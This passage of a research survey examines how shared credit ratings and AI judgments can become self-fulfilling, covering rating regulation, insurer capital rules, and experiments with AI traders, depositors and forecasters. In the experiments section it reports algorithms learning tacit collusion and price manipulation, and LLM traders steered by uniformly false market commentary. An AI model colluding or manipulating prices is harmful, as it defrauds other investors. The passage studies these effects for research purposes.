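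One of the liability rules, Section 939G, backfired immediately. It made agencies legally responsible, as experts, for ratings that issuers quoted in their registration documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. New asset-backed securities could not go on sale without those ratings, and the market froze until the SEC suspended the rule for them. Other rules still depended on the ratings, and regulators needed to remove that dependence before Congress could safely impose liability that made the agencies withhold them.

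Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, studied 1,180 rating events over a longer period, from 2003 to May 2014. They found that prices reacted more strongly to downgrades after the law than before the financial crisis, but only for bonds of simple companies, such as those with few lines of business. Prices of these bonds fell by an extra 0.71 to 1.11 percent, depending on how simplicity was measured. The reaction did not change for complex companies, whose finances cost more to investigate.

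Jankowitsch and colleagues also come closer to testing section 939A. Insurers and mutual funds still used ratings in their capital rules and investment policies after 2010, so the law had reduced their reliance on ratings less than that of other investors. The stronger price reactions occurred mainly in bonds that these two groups held little of. Jankowitsch and colleagues infer that agencies work harder to inform investors when fewer investors are obliged to use ratings regardless of the ratings' quality.

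Their result is discouraging if section 939A was meant to reduce the feedback, because prices moved more where investors were freest to ignore the ratings. If the ratings had improved, the stronger reaction does no harm when the agency is right, but it makes the agency's remaining mistakes more harmful. Neither study measured forced selling, so the most likely effect of section 939A remains untested.

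### Advice and conditional promises elsewhere

Other governments adopted a milder version of the same idea. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published principles for reducing reliance on ratings. Regulators were to replace references to ratings "wherever possible", and investors were to make their own assessments. The European Union followed with a regulation in 2013. It required financial institutions not to rely on ratings "solely or mechanistically", and it set 2020 as the date for deleting references to ratings from EU law, provided that appropriate alternatives had been found. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) compares the regulation with section 939A.

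The condition has proved hard to meet. De Pascalis lists the qualities that regulators and legislators wanted in an alternative to ratings: it should distinguish reliably between levels of risk, apply consistently to every kind of debt, adjust promptly as risks change, adapt to new kinds of finance and be simple enough for a small bank to use. Participants in the debate admitted that ratings already had these qualities. An alternative that also had them, as a cheap AI credit model could, would probably restore the feedback, because every bank would apply it in the same way and respond to its changes at the same time.

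No study measures whether the FSB's principles or the EU's regulation reduced forced selling. The European Central Bank, at least, still relied on a rating limit in 2020.

### Suspending the rule in an emergency

Banks borrow from the European Central Bank (ECB) by pledging bonds and other assets as collateral, and the ECB normally accepts only those rated BBB- or better. When the pandemic threatened mass downgrades, this limit could have left banks short of collateral just as they needed to borrow, and given them a reason to sell the downgraded bonds. On 22 April 2020 the ECB announced that, until September 2021, it would keep accepting bonds that had qualified on 7 April, as long as their ratings stayed at BB or higher.

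The Federal Reserve had a similar limit in its plan, announced in March, to buy investment-grade corporate bonds. On 9 April it extended the plan to companies that had lost that grade after 22 March, as long as their ratings were no lower than BB-. Both central banks used the rating on a date before the trouble instead of the current rating, so new downgrades did not have their usual effect. They also kept a lower limit, so a company that fell far enough would still have lost its access. Section 939A had required the Federal Reserve to remove ratings from its regulations, but the Federal Reserve still used them to decide which bonds to buy.

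Bond prices recovered after the Federal Reserve's announcements, weeks before it bought anything. *When Selling Becomes Viral* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2021) found that the prices of safe corporate bonds had fallen below the level implied by the cost of insuring them against default, and that this gap disappeared after the Federal Reserve promised to buy. They think the best explanation for the crash is that investors such as mutual funds urgently needed cash. If so, rules about ratings did not cause most of the selling, and suspending them cannot explain much of the recovery. The April announcement also came with a large package of other lending, so the change in prices cannot be attributed to the offer to downgraded companies alone.

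Only somebody with authority over a rule can suspend it. The ECB could relax its own collateral limit in a day, but nobody could have suspended the triggers in thousands of private contracts. A regulator could stop lenders from acting on a faulty AI score only if it knew which firms' software used the score and could order them to switch it off.

### Reliance that came back

Removing or refining one use of ratings can create demand for another. The capital that American life insurers must hold against corporate bonds still depends on the bonds' ratings, and in 2021 regulators replaced the old six rating classes with twenty. Under the old classes, an insurer could earn a higher yield by choosing A- bonds over AAA ones without holding more capital. The new scale requires 16 cents of capital for a $100 bond rated AAA and $1.02 for one rated A-. Having more classes should also weaken the feedback,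 because each step down now adds less to the required capital than a fall from one old class to the next did.

*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that insurers responded by buying more bonds with private ratings, which an agency gives to the parties concerned but does not publish. The share of life insurers' bonds with such ratings rose from about 5 percent at the end of 2020 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2024. The increase was largest among insurers whose capital requirements would have risen most under the reform, especially those with little capital to spare.

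Private ratings were also more lenient. When one company issued both kinds of bond in the same quarter, the privately rated one had a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower. Among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones yielded 0.95 percentage points more, which suggests that investors did not consider the grades equivalent. After Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for the leniency, about half of the apparent fall in the riskiness of insurers' portfolios disappeared. They estimate that the reform created $33.3 billion of extra demand for such debt by the end of 2024. Companies with closer ties to the affected insurers also became more likely to issue it.

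A private rating has its effect almost entirely through rules tied to ratings. Other lenders cannot see a private downgrade, so it should not frighten them, but it can still oblige the insurer that holds the bond to find more capital. Secrecy therefore makes a general run less likely, but it also makes errors in the ratings harder to find. If many private ratings turn out to be too high for the same reason, insurers will discover their losses together, as they did with mortgage securities.

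The agencies have developed a milder form of trigger in their own reports. S&P now often prints the financial ratio at which it might downgrade a company, such as debt greater than four times yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar deductions. According to Huang and colleagues, the share of S&P's company reports that included a threshold for one of its two main ratios rose from 9 percent in 2007 to 70 percent in 2012. They call these thresholds soft triggers because crossing one has no contractual consequences. S&P downgraded the company or worsened its outlook within a year after 32 percent of breaches, compared with 18 percent in general.

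Companies pay attention to the thresholds. Unusually few had ratios just past their published threshold. Huang and colleagues found no such gap at the average threshold for similar companies, which suggests that managers were aiming at the one S&P published. Companies with tight thresholds later borrowed less, kept more of their own capital and had better profit margins. S&P gives tight thresholds to weak companies, some of which would have improved anyway, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect. Companies with tight thresholds still crossed them more often than other companies crossed theirs.

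Soft triggers may do more good than harm. A borrower can keep a warning from coming true by paying off debt, and S&P can still decide that a breach does not matter. But investors can calculate the ratios themselves, and share and bond prices already fall when S&P publishes a tight new threshold. If funds or automated trading programs sold whenever a company crossed a threshold, they would turn S&P's tentative statement into a hard rule, whatever S&P decided about the breach.

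### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the evidence that they weakened the feedback, whether or not they were wise.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower capital charges for insurers' mortgage securities, 2009 | Extra selling after downgrades almost disappeared, while it continued for other bonds | The charge and the assessor changed together |
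| 2 | Reluctance to downgrade borrowers with rating-based interest | Fewer downgrades of the same borrowers when they cost more | It worked by making ratings less accurate |
| 3 | Published thresholds | Companies borrowed less and stayed on the safe side of the limit | Weak companies may have improved anyway |
| 4 | Removing triggers from contracts | A few energy companies fell to junk without immediate collapse | No comparison group |
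| 5 | Emergency suspension, 2020 | Bond prices recovered | Much larger interventions happened at the same time |
| 6 | Section 939A | Prices reacted more strongly to some downgrades, the opposite of what was hoped | Neither study measured forced selling |
| 7 | Disclosure, agencies' stress tests, the FSB's principles and the EU regulation | None on the feedback itself | Companies, regulators and investors could comply without changing what a downgrade did |

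Trigger removal deserves more confidence than its rank suggests, because it takes no statistical study to establish that a bank cannot demand early repayment under a clause that no longer exists. The cases do not show how often companies would have failed without the removal, or how often lenders found another way to leave. Section 939A applies similar logic to the bonds that banks hold, but it did not cover state insurance rules, fund managers' policies or private loan contracts, where many of the links between a downgrade and a forced action remained.

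## Experiments and simulations with AI traders and advisers

There is not yet a record of AI judgments shared by many actors comparable to the century of records on credit ratings, so researchers study them by placing AI models in small artificial markets as traders, investors or depositors. A shared AI judgment can be self-fulfilling only if the models (or the many copies of one model) reach the same judgment and acting on it changes what they judged. Most of the experiments test only one of these conditions, and a finding that models behave similarly is easily mistaken for evidence that their judgments are self-fulfilling.

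### How alike the models are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. Each scenario described the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, the recent trend, the price's volatility, and analysts' opinions.

Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the value, so the team first removed that part of the models' behaviour. For each model, they fitted a straight line that predicted its trades from the gap between price and value, and kept the part of the trades that the line did not explain. These remainders cancel out in a large crowd if they differ at random from one model to the next, but they push the whole crowd's trading in the same direction if they are alike.

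The remainders were similar, and more so among more capable models. The team measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they used the pair's average capability and whether one company had made both models to predict how similar the remainders would be. These two factors explained 47.5 percent of the variation between pairs (R²) with Elo ratings and 58.0 percent with MMLU-Pro. Sharing a maker had no significant effect. A bank that buys a second opinion from another company's model may therefore get much the same opinion.

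This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A remainder also includes the model's response to the trend and to the analysts, so it is not necessarily an error. The more capable models may have seemed similar because they read the scenarios more carefully. An earlier comparison of more than 350 language models, which Ross and colleagues cite, is better evidence of shared mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

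Similar remainders limit how much a crowd can gain from its size. If N models each have remainders with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models is ρ, then

variance of the crowd's average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as models join. The second is the correlation floor, the part of the group's error that remains however many models it has. In this experiment σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Eight unrelated models would have reduced the variance to 0.0026, but eight models this similar reduce it only to 0.0114. An unlimited number of models this similar would do about as well as two unrelated ones.

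The ten invented lenders show roughly what a correlation of 0.48 would mean for a borrower. One simple way to give their mistakes that correlation is to have all ten follow a single source 48 percent of the time and judge independently otherwise. If each lender still misjudges a sound firm a tenth of the time, the chance that four or more do so together is 5.5 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for independent lenders and 10 percent for lenders who always share a source. Models this similar would therefore carry roughly half the risk of a single model.

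### A market that cannot prove its traders right

Ross and colleagues then let copies of one model trade with each other in a simulated market for a single asset, alongside other traders that bought and sold at random. The price rose or fell with the balance of orders. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The AI traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value.

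When the AI traders had sound information, replacing more of the random traders with them narrowed the average gap between price and value for all three models tested. When every trader was an AI, the average gap was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest average gap because it traded the most cautiously and so corrected less of each gap.

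The researchers then had every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was a harmless mixture of good and bad news, the AI traders still improved the market. In another condition, all eight pieces said that the displayed estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When the value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, the traders should have bought, but the commentary implied that the asset was worth about 90, so many sold. In a market full of AI traders, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini.

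Sonnet's result fits the paper's title, but it rests on three models and three runs of each condition. The falsehood also came from the researchers rather than a model. The experiment measured how readily AI traders follow a bad source they all read, which depends little on how similar the models are. Ross and colleagues accept that the commentary would also have misled different models at the same time.

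The traders could not lower the asset's true value, because it followed a timetable that the researchers had fixed in advance. Feedback strength would therefore be zero in Meng and Chen's formula for how strongly AI errors reinforce themselves. Selling pushed the price towards the traders' mistaken estimate, so anyone who saw only the price might have thought them right, but the asset was still worth 120. The case therefore resembles the high ratings of mortgage securities before 2007, a shared error that did great damage without coming true. If the asset had been a company's bond, a lower price could have raised the company's borrowing costs and made the bond worth less, but the simulation did not include a company.

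### Investors who gain by leaving first

In a run on a fund, a judgment can be self-fulfilling. The ECB research bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (May 2026) summarises experiments that Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues describe in full in *Ex Machina* (2026). The fund has 50 shares, and thirty AI investors each decide whether to redeem their share for 1 now or stay invested. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, so each redemption costs those who remain.

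Stayers' earnings also depend on the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor who expects more than 20 others to redeem should therefore redeem too. Between a strength of 0.5 and about 0.77, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes, like the two ratings that could each prove accurate for Manso's firm. Whatever the others do, investors should redeem from a weaker fund and stay in a stronger one.

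The researchers tested two kinds of investor. One used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the higher score. After 500,000 rounds of practice, these investors acted together. When the fund's return was certain, they all left if the strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above.

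The algorithms behaved much worse when the fund could default. In this version, the strength was the probability that the fund paid out, and those who stayed got nothing if it defaulted, so the average return was the same as before. The algorithms now ran from funds with a strength of up to about 0.85. Each default lowered the score for staying, while the score for leaving never changed. Once an algorithm stopped staying, it had few chances to correct the low score. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which never sits on any stove again after being burned once.

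Only part of this run is self-fulfilling. In a fund with a strength of 0.7, each algorithm is right to leave once the others leave. At 0.8, an algorithm that stayed would have earned 1.05 on average even if all 29 others had left, and 1.60 if they had all stayed. Leaving was a mistake at this strength, and it lasted because the algorithms had almost stopped testing what would happen if they stayed. For the same reason, the town council that never tried tax relief could not discover that the forecast was false.

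The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They all left weak funds and all stayed in strong ones, with or without the risk of default. At strengths between 0.5 and 0.77, some left and others stayed, although every copy received the same prompt and the researchers had set randomness to the minimum. The copies usually calculated correctly how many departures would make leaving worthwhile, but they differed in what they assumed about the other investors. At a strength of 0.55, some assumed that everyone would choose the outcome best for all, some assumed that everyone would play safe, and some treated each investor's choice as a coin toss.

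The split mostly disappeared when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. The copies then all reasoned that each investor would leave if its estimate fell below a threshold, about 0.57 for this fund. The ECB bulletin describes this as agreement on the same action, but the fuller paper shows that the copies agreed on a rule, and that at a strength of 0.55 their differing estimates led 16 to leave and 14 to stay. The rule makes a fund with a strength between 0.5 and 0.57 likely to suffer a run, although its investors would do better if they all stayed.

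### Why copies of one model agree in one study and disagree in another

Ross and colleagues found that different models behave alike, while Anand and colleagues found that copies of one model do not. Part of this apparent contradiction comes from how each team measured behaviour. Ross's team averaged five answers from each model to every scenario before comparing models, which removes most of the variation between copies that Anand's team studied.

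The experiments also involved different kinds of question. There is a right answer to what an asset is worth, and better models come closer to it. Whether to leave a fund of moderate strength has two right answers, depending on what everyone else does, and the prompt gave no reason to expect the others to leave rather than stay, or the reverse. The false commentary in Ross's market did give traders a reason to expect one outcome, because they all received the same story.

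A single shared message could lead a crowd that had been split to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) saw something close to this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They gave 50 AI agents, all running on a GPT model, a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that other drivers might follow the tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. Agents built on two other families of models shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

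In this case the shared expectation was self-defeating, since the agents avoided a road because they expected a crowd, which then did not come. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. At a bank, a shared expectation could instead fulfil itself. If one sentence made 50 depositors expect the others to withdraw, and they all withdrew, their expectation would prove correct.

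### Banks that fail because AI depositors leave

Language models caused many more bank runs in a study that let them react to each other. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of one model, who decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank could pay everyone if they stayed. When its cash ran out, it had to sell assets at a discount, and the depositors saw the damage to its finances one round later. The study ran the simulation five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 77 percent of the 35 simulations.

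A second version resembles the cases of South Africa's Land Bank and Pacific Gas and Electric's short-term lenders. Eight creditors lend to a borrower whose debts fall due before its assets pay out, and each decides at maturity whether to renew its loan. The borrower defaulted in 83 percent of runs. In 26 of the 29 defaults, it ran out of money before any of its assets paid out.

These failures pass Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the bank and the borrower would have survived if the models had expected them to. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often real AI depositors would cause a run, since the researchers chose finances that made failure likely without coordination. The experiment also encouraged runs by having each depositor state a probability of withdrawing, then drawing the action at random. A depositor that gave 5 percent every time would have a 46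 percent chance of withdrawing within the 12 rounds, and the others would then react to the withdrawal.

That design may explain why the language models in the fund experiment, which chose outright and only once, seemed calmer. The choice of model probably mattered too. The fund experiment used a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek was the only one of the seven models whose bank survived all five runs. With two GPT models, Claude Sonnet and GLM, the bank failed every time. DeepSeek was no safer in general, since its borrower defaulted in all five runs of the lending version.

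Fu and colleagues also tested three ways to stop the runs, each based on promises that the program enforced. Letting depositors form a coalition whose members agreed to stay cut bank failures from 77 to 26 percent. Letting the bank ask for such promises without paying for them cut failures to 29 percent, but letting it pay cut them only to 46 percent. Promised payments add to what the bank owes, so it offered few. In the lending version, promises made to the borrower without payment worked best.

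The timing of commitments mattered more than the amount of money. When depositors or creditors had committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, 82 percent of simulations ended well, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less. Depositors who had promised nothing also became less likely to withdraw when they could see that others had committed funds. Chicago's banks did something similar informally when they held off demanding their money. With one GPT model, the bank still failed in all five simulations with a coalition, so the remedy's success also depends on the model.

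Deposit insurance is the usual protection against runs on real banks. Ruaño and Rajan (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated AI depositors who influence each other through a social network, using the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank as a benchmark. Of the uninsured depositors, 81.3 percent withdrew, compared with 34.5 percent of the insured. They regard the insured rate as consistent with insurance removing the motive to run. That reading is generous, because a third of the insured depositors withdrew even though they had almost nothing to gain.

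### Forecasts that set the price

A judgment comes true most directly when the outcome is made of judgments. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earn more the closer they come. The asset pays 3 per period and cash earns 5 percent, so the asset is worth 60. But the price depends on what the participants expect next:

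price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05.

If all six forecasters always forecast 60, the price is 60. If they always forecast 100, the price is 98.1, so they are wrong by only 1.9 and earn 93 percent of the maximum reward. If they forecast that the gap between the price and 60 will grow by 5 percent each period, their forecasts are exactly right until they reach 1,000, the highest forecast the experiment allows.

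The researchers ran this market with 15 language models, using six copies of one model at a time. Five models produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Four of the five did so every time. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six markets. With three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, prices stayed at or very near 60. With the other seven, prices moved away from 60 but didn't form a bubble.

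Models of medium ability were the most likely to produce bubbles. Weak models could not extrapolate a trend, and the strongest worked out that the asset was worth 60. Qwen3-14B always produced bubbles, but they stopped when the researchers switched off its reasoning. In this setting, a more capable model is therefore safer only when the others are capable too.

Mixing different models did not reliably prevent bubbles. In markets that combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, a bubble appeared in 26 of 50 runs. When Gemini 3 Flash was placed among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60, the asset's fundamental value, and earned less than it could have because the experiment rewarded only accurate price forecasts. It then started predicting what the others would predict, earned more than they did, and made the price swings larger. A lender who knows that a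 borrower is sound faces the same problem when other lenders are leaving, so a dissenting opinion protects the borrower only if the lenders who hold it can afford to keep acting on it.

People can also make an AI's predictions of their own behaviour more accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its prediction method never changed. Participants' estimates of its accuracy did not rise, averaging 57.6 percent throughout. The effect is modest, and each prediction concerned a single person, but anyone who saw only the AI's accuracy record would have concluded that it was improving.

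### Selling by rule

The experiments described so far concern what models conclude. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) examines how much of the danger comes from the automatic rules around them. The paper simulates a future in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American stocks, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents cut their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 percent halve them after a loss of 15 percent. The simulation bases its returns on real share prices between 1990 and 2022.

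In Kohli's model, clients' views vary together as if there were only about two independent investors, however many clients there are. This follows from three inputs. One company's chatbot has 80.5 percent of worldwide use. Different companies' models share 48 percent of the variation in their views, a figure taken from the correlation floor that Ross's team measured. And 40 percent of each view is personal to the client, an assumption with no source. If 80 percent were personal, the formula would give about six investors. At 40 percent, even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise the number of independent investors only to 3.5.

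Although the agents in the simulation have only two investors' worth of opinion among them, their similar views mostly lead them to sell one stock and buy another, which crowds them into the same shares but leaves the index almost unchanged. The index falls when many agents cut all their holdings at once, mainly because of the risk rules. Kohli measures the damage by the drop in the index that the agents cause in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. This drop is about 0.6 percent when the agents manage 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they manage 5 percent and 2.2 percent when they manage 15 percent.

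The table gives the effect of several remedies on that worst-case drop, with agents managing 5 percent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the worst-case drop |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | +0.2%, no measurable change |
| Views that are 80 percent personal | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's view | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' share of daily trading | −35% |
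| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, a limit and different settings together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients, and it reduced the drop by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions. Used alone, varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and trading more slowly worked best for rules that respond to losses. Insurers' forced selling likewise fell after 2009 largely because a bad assessment cost them less and the cost varied with each insurer's own accounts.

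There are reasons to be cautious about the result on providers. It comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, Kohli. The simulation uses no language model, and its "views" are random numbers with a chosen degree of similarity. These views have only a small influence on each portfolio, and the share of a client's money meant for stocks is fixed. The simulation therefore leaves out the question a frightened client is most likely to ask, whether to get out of the market altogether. If millions of clients sold on the same model's advice, they would move the whole index.

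Kohli's own misinformation test gives a similar result. When one provider's agents receive a falsely pessimistic view for five days, the index falls by 1.05 percent if that provider has 80 percent of the agents and by 0.19 percent if it has 10 percent. Having more providers thus doesn't reduce selling caused by shared rules, but it greatly reduces the harm from one provider's mistake. It doesn't help when the same false information reaches every provider.

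In this simulation too, most of the damage comes from many agents reacting at once to the same outside event, and the selling is only slightly self-reinforcing. A rule that sells when prices swing could in principle prove itself right, because the selling makes prices swing more. But when Kohli gave every client an automatic rule and made prices respond more strongly to large orders, each round of selling triggered further selling only about 6 percent as large. The damage can still be large. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10 percent of the market made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper, but in a replay of 2008 they made it slightly shallower.

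### Speculators that learn to move prices

The agents in all of these studies react to prices without trying to control them. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two projects with economists Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which Q-learning algorithms learned to influence prices for profit. The algorithms act as speculators who have information about an asset's value. If they compete, they trade aggressively on that information and reduce each other's profits.

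In the first project, the algorithms often learned to hold back without communicating or being told to collude. When there was little random trading, they learned that the others would punish a trade aggressive enough to move the price past a certain point. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because a few bad results had taught them to avoid aggressive trades, much like the hot stove effect. When they held back, prices reflected less of what the speculators knew.

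In the second project the algorithms could also plan ahead. After good news about an asset, they bought together until the price was above the asset's true value, then sold to investors who buy because a price has been rising. Luohan Academy's announcement of a talk by Dou, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds that this happens when such investors strongly influence prices, and that the algorithms could also create and exploit prices that were too low.

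Investors who follow prices are right for a while, because the price keeps rising, partly through their own purchases. But the asset is worth no more than before, and the price returns to the asset's true value. The algorithms judge the asset correctly from the start. They manipulate the market by making these investors' forecast come true and profiting when it stops being true. Hudson's point that ordinary training does not reward a forecaster for steering events does not apply to these algorithms, because they learned in a market that their own trades moved.

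Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm can't tell a laboratory from a real market. The argument holds for the algorithm but not for the rest of the market, because the researchers programmed the investors who follow prices, and real ones might learn to stop buying.

### Which experiments let a judgment come true

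The table sorts the experiments by whether the actors shared a judgment and whether acting on it could make it true.

| Experiment | Judgment | Did the actors share it? | Could acting on it make it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | The asset is worth less than it seems | Yes, the researchers supplied it | No, the value was fixed in advance |
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Leaving the fund pays more | Yes, after training | Yes for middling funds, no for strong ones |
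| Anand and colleagues, language models | The other investors will leave | Only in part | Yes for middling funds |
| Fu and colleagues | The bank or borrower will fail | Largely, as copies of one model | Yes |
| Saxena and colleagues | The price will rise | Often | Yes, almost completely |
| Ezaki and colleagues | The other drivers will crowd one road | Yes, after one added sentence | No, it made itself false |
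| *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* | This person will make a certain choice | No, each concerned one person | Yes, to a modest degree |
| Kohli | The market has become risky | Yes, through programmed rules | Slightly |
| Goldstein, planning algorithms | The price will keep rising | Yes, among programmed investors | For a while |

None of these studies has an AI model misjudge a borrower on its own and pass that judgment to many lenders who could then cause the default it predicts. The bank study by Fu and colleagues comes closest, but each depositor judged the bank for themselves and was not told what an AI had concluded.

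## Algorithmic assessments that many people already use

Millions of people already consult the same algorithms about what a house is worth, what rent to charge or which shares to buy. Economists have measured how some of these assessments move prices, which provides field evidence to compare with the simulations. None of this evidence concerns how lenders judge borrowers, but it shows how strongly people respond to a shared assessment and whether errors in the assessment grow or fade.

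### House prices

The American property website Zillow publishes an algorithm's estimate of the market value of each of 104 million homes, called the Zestimate. Buyers and sellers see the same figure, which appears just below the asking price when a home is for sale. No rule or contract makes them act on it, so it affects prices only through the information it gives them.

The algorithm averages the prices of similar homes, including asking prices and sale prices that earlier Zestimates may have influenced. If a Zestimate is too high, the owner may ask too much, the algorithm may use that asking price as evidence of a high value, and the error may spread to the neighbours' homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) cites a theoretical model by Nikhil Malik in which such a loop becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, and tries to measure how strong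 the loop is in practice.

The researchers recorded the Zestimates and any sale details of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh about every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. To test whether Zestimates affect prices, they used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each change abruptly moved most Zestimates for reasons unrelated to the homes themselves, much as Moody's regraded thousands of borrowers in 1982 and 2010 that had not themselves changed. Simply comparing estimates with prices would show little, because both are higher for better homes.

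When Zillow's Zestimate was 1 percent higher before a home went on sale, the owner asked 0.73 percent more, or 0.58 percent more in a stricter comparison limited to about a month on either side of each change. Buyers responded much less. For a given asking price, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by only 0.08 percent. So if Zillow overvalues a $300,000 house by 10 percent, the owner will ask for about $22,000 more, but the Zestimate's direct effect on the buyer will add only about $2,400 to the sale price.

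When an owner lists a home for sale, Zillow moves the Zestimate, its estimate of the home's value, towards the asking price. In March 2022 the company claimed a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. Most of the difference probably reflects what sellers know about their own homes, but some of the accuracy must come from sellers who looked at the Zestimate before choosing a price.

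Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised their Zestimates by an average of 20 percent. Asking prices jumped, sale prices rose less, and both returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. The error faded because each response was smaller than the change that caused it. Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out when averaged over many homes.

The simulation may make errors fade too quickly. As the paper describes it, the sale price depends on the Zestimate but not on the inflated asking price. In the real data, homes with a 1 percent higher asking price and the same Zestimate sold for 0.94 percent more. Much of that difference must reflect better homes. But if all of it came from the higher asking price itself, a Zestimate that was 1 percent too high would raise the sale price by about 0.75 percent. The error would still shrink with each round of sales, but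 more slowly. The simulation also starts with a single error. An algorithm that overvalued the same type of home every month would keep those prices too high for as long as it did so.

The start of the pandemic provided a test with real sales. In some postal districts, homes already on the market sold for more than expected relative to their asking prices, and in others for less. If the loop preserved such chance differences, the gap between the two groups should have lasted. In May and June 2020, asking prices were about 4 percent higher in the first group and sale prices about 5 percent higher. By November and December, asking prices were about 2 percent higher and sale prices slightly lower, and neither difference was statistically significant.

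This result is weaker than it sounds. In the same two months, the Zestimates of homes about to go on sale were still 4 percent higher in the lucky districts, compared with 5.6 percent at the start. The margin of error is wide enough that the gap could have disappeared or grown. The data also cover only three cities and cannot show whether a high Zestimate persuades people to sell.

Still, both tests suggest that the Zestimate affects prices without making its errors come true. A buyer who pays too much for a house gives the next buyer little reason to do the same, unlike a depositor whose withdrawal from a bank can lead others to withdraw.

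### Rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each flat. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate from the company's figures that landlords use it for 4.2 million flats, including more than 30 percent of all flats in buildings with 20 or more. The program's main screen lets a manager accept the recommended rents or review them, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations.

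To recommend a rent, the software has to forecast how many flats will find tenants at that rent. An invented example shows how such a forecast can come true because many landlords follow the recommendation. A city has many similar buildings, each with 100 flats. A building loses seven tenants if it raises its rent by $100, and gains five if all the others raise theirs by $100.

| Rent in this building | Rent in the other buildings | Flats let | Monthly income |
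|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | 95 | $142,500 |
| $1,600 | $1,500 | 88 | $140,800 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | 93 | $148,800 |
| $1,500 | $1,600 | 100 | $150,000 |

Suppose the software recommends $1,600 to everyone and forecasts that each building will fill 93 flats. If only one landlord follows the advice, the forecast is wrong and the landlord loses money. If they all follow it, the forecast is exactly right, because tenants have nowhere cheaper to go. This can happen without the software's maker intending it. A model that learned from years when most landlords moved their rents together would find that a building loses two tenants instead of seven when it raises rent by $100, and later results would confirm this. Calder-Wang and Kim note that nobody outside the company knows whether the software estimates how tenants respond to one landlord's rent or to the rents of all its users.

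The last row of the table shows that when the other landlords charge $1,600, any one landlord would earn more by ignoring the advice and going back to $1,500. The high rent therefore lasts only while landlords keep following the advice. In a bank run, by contrast, each depositor gains by doing what the others do.

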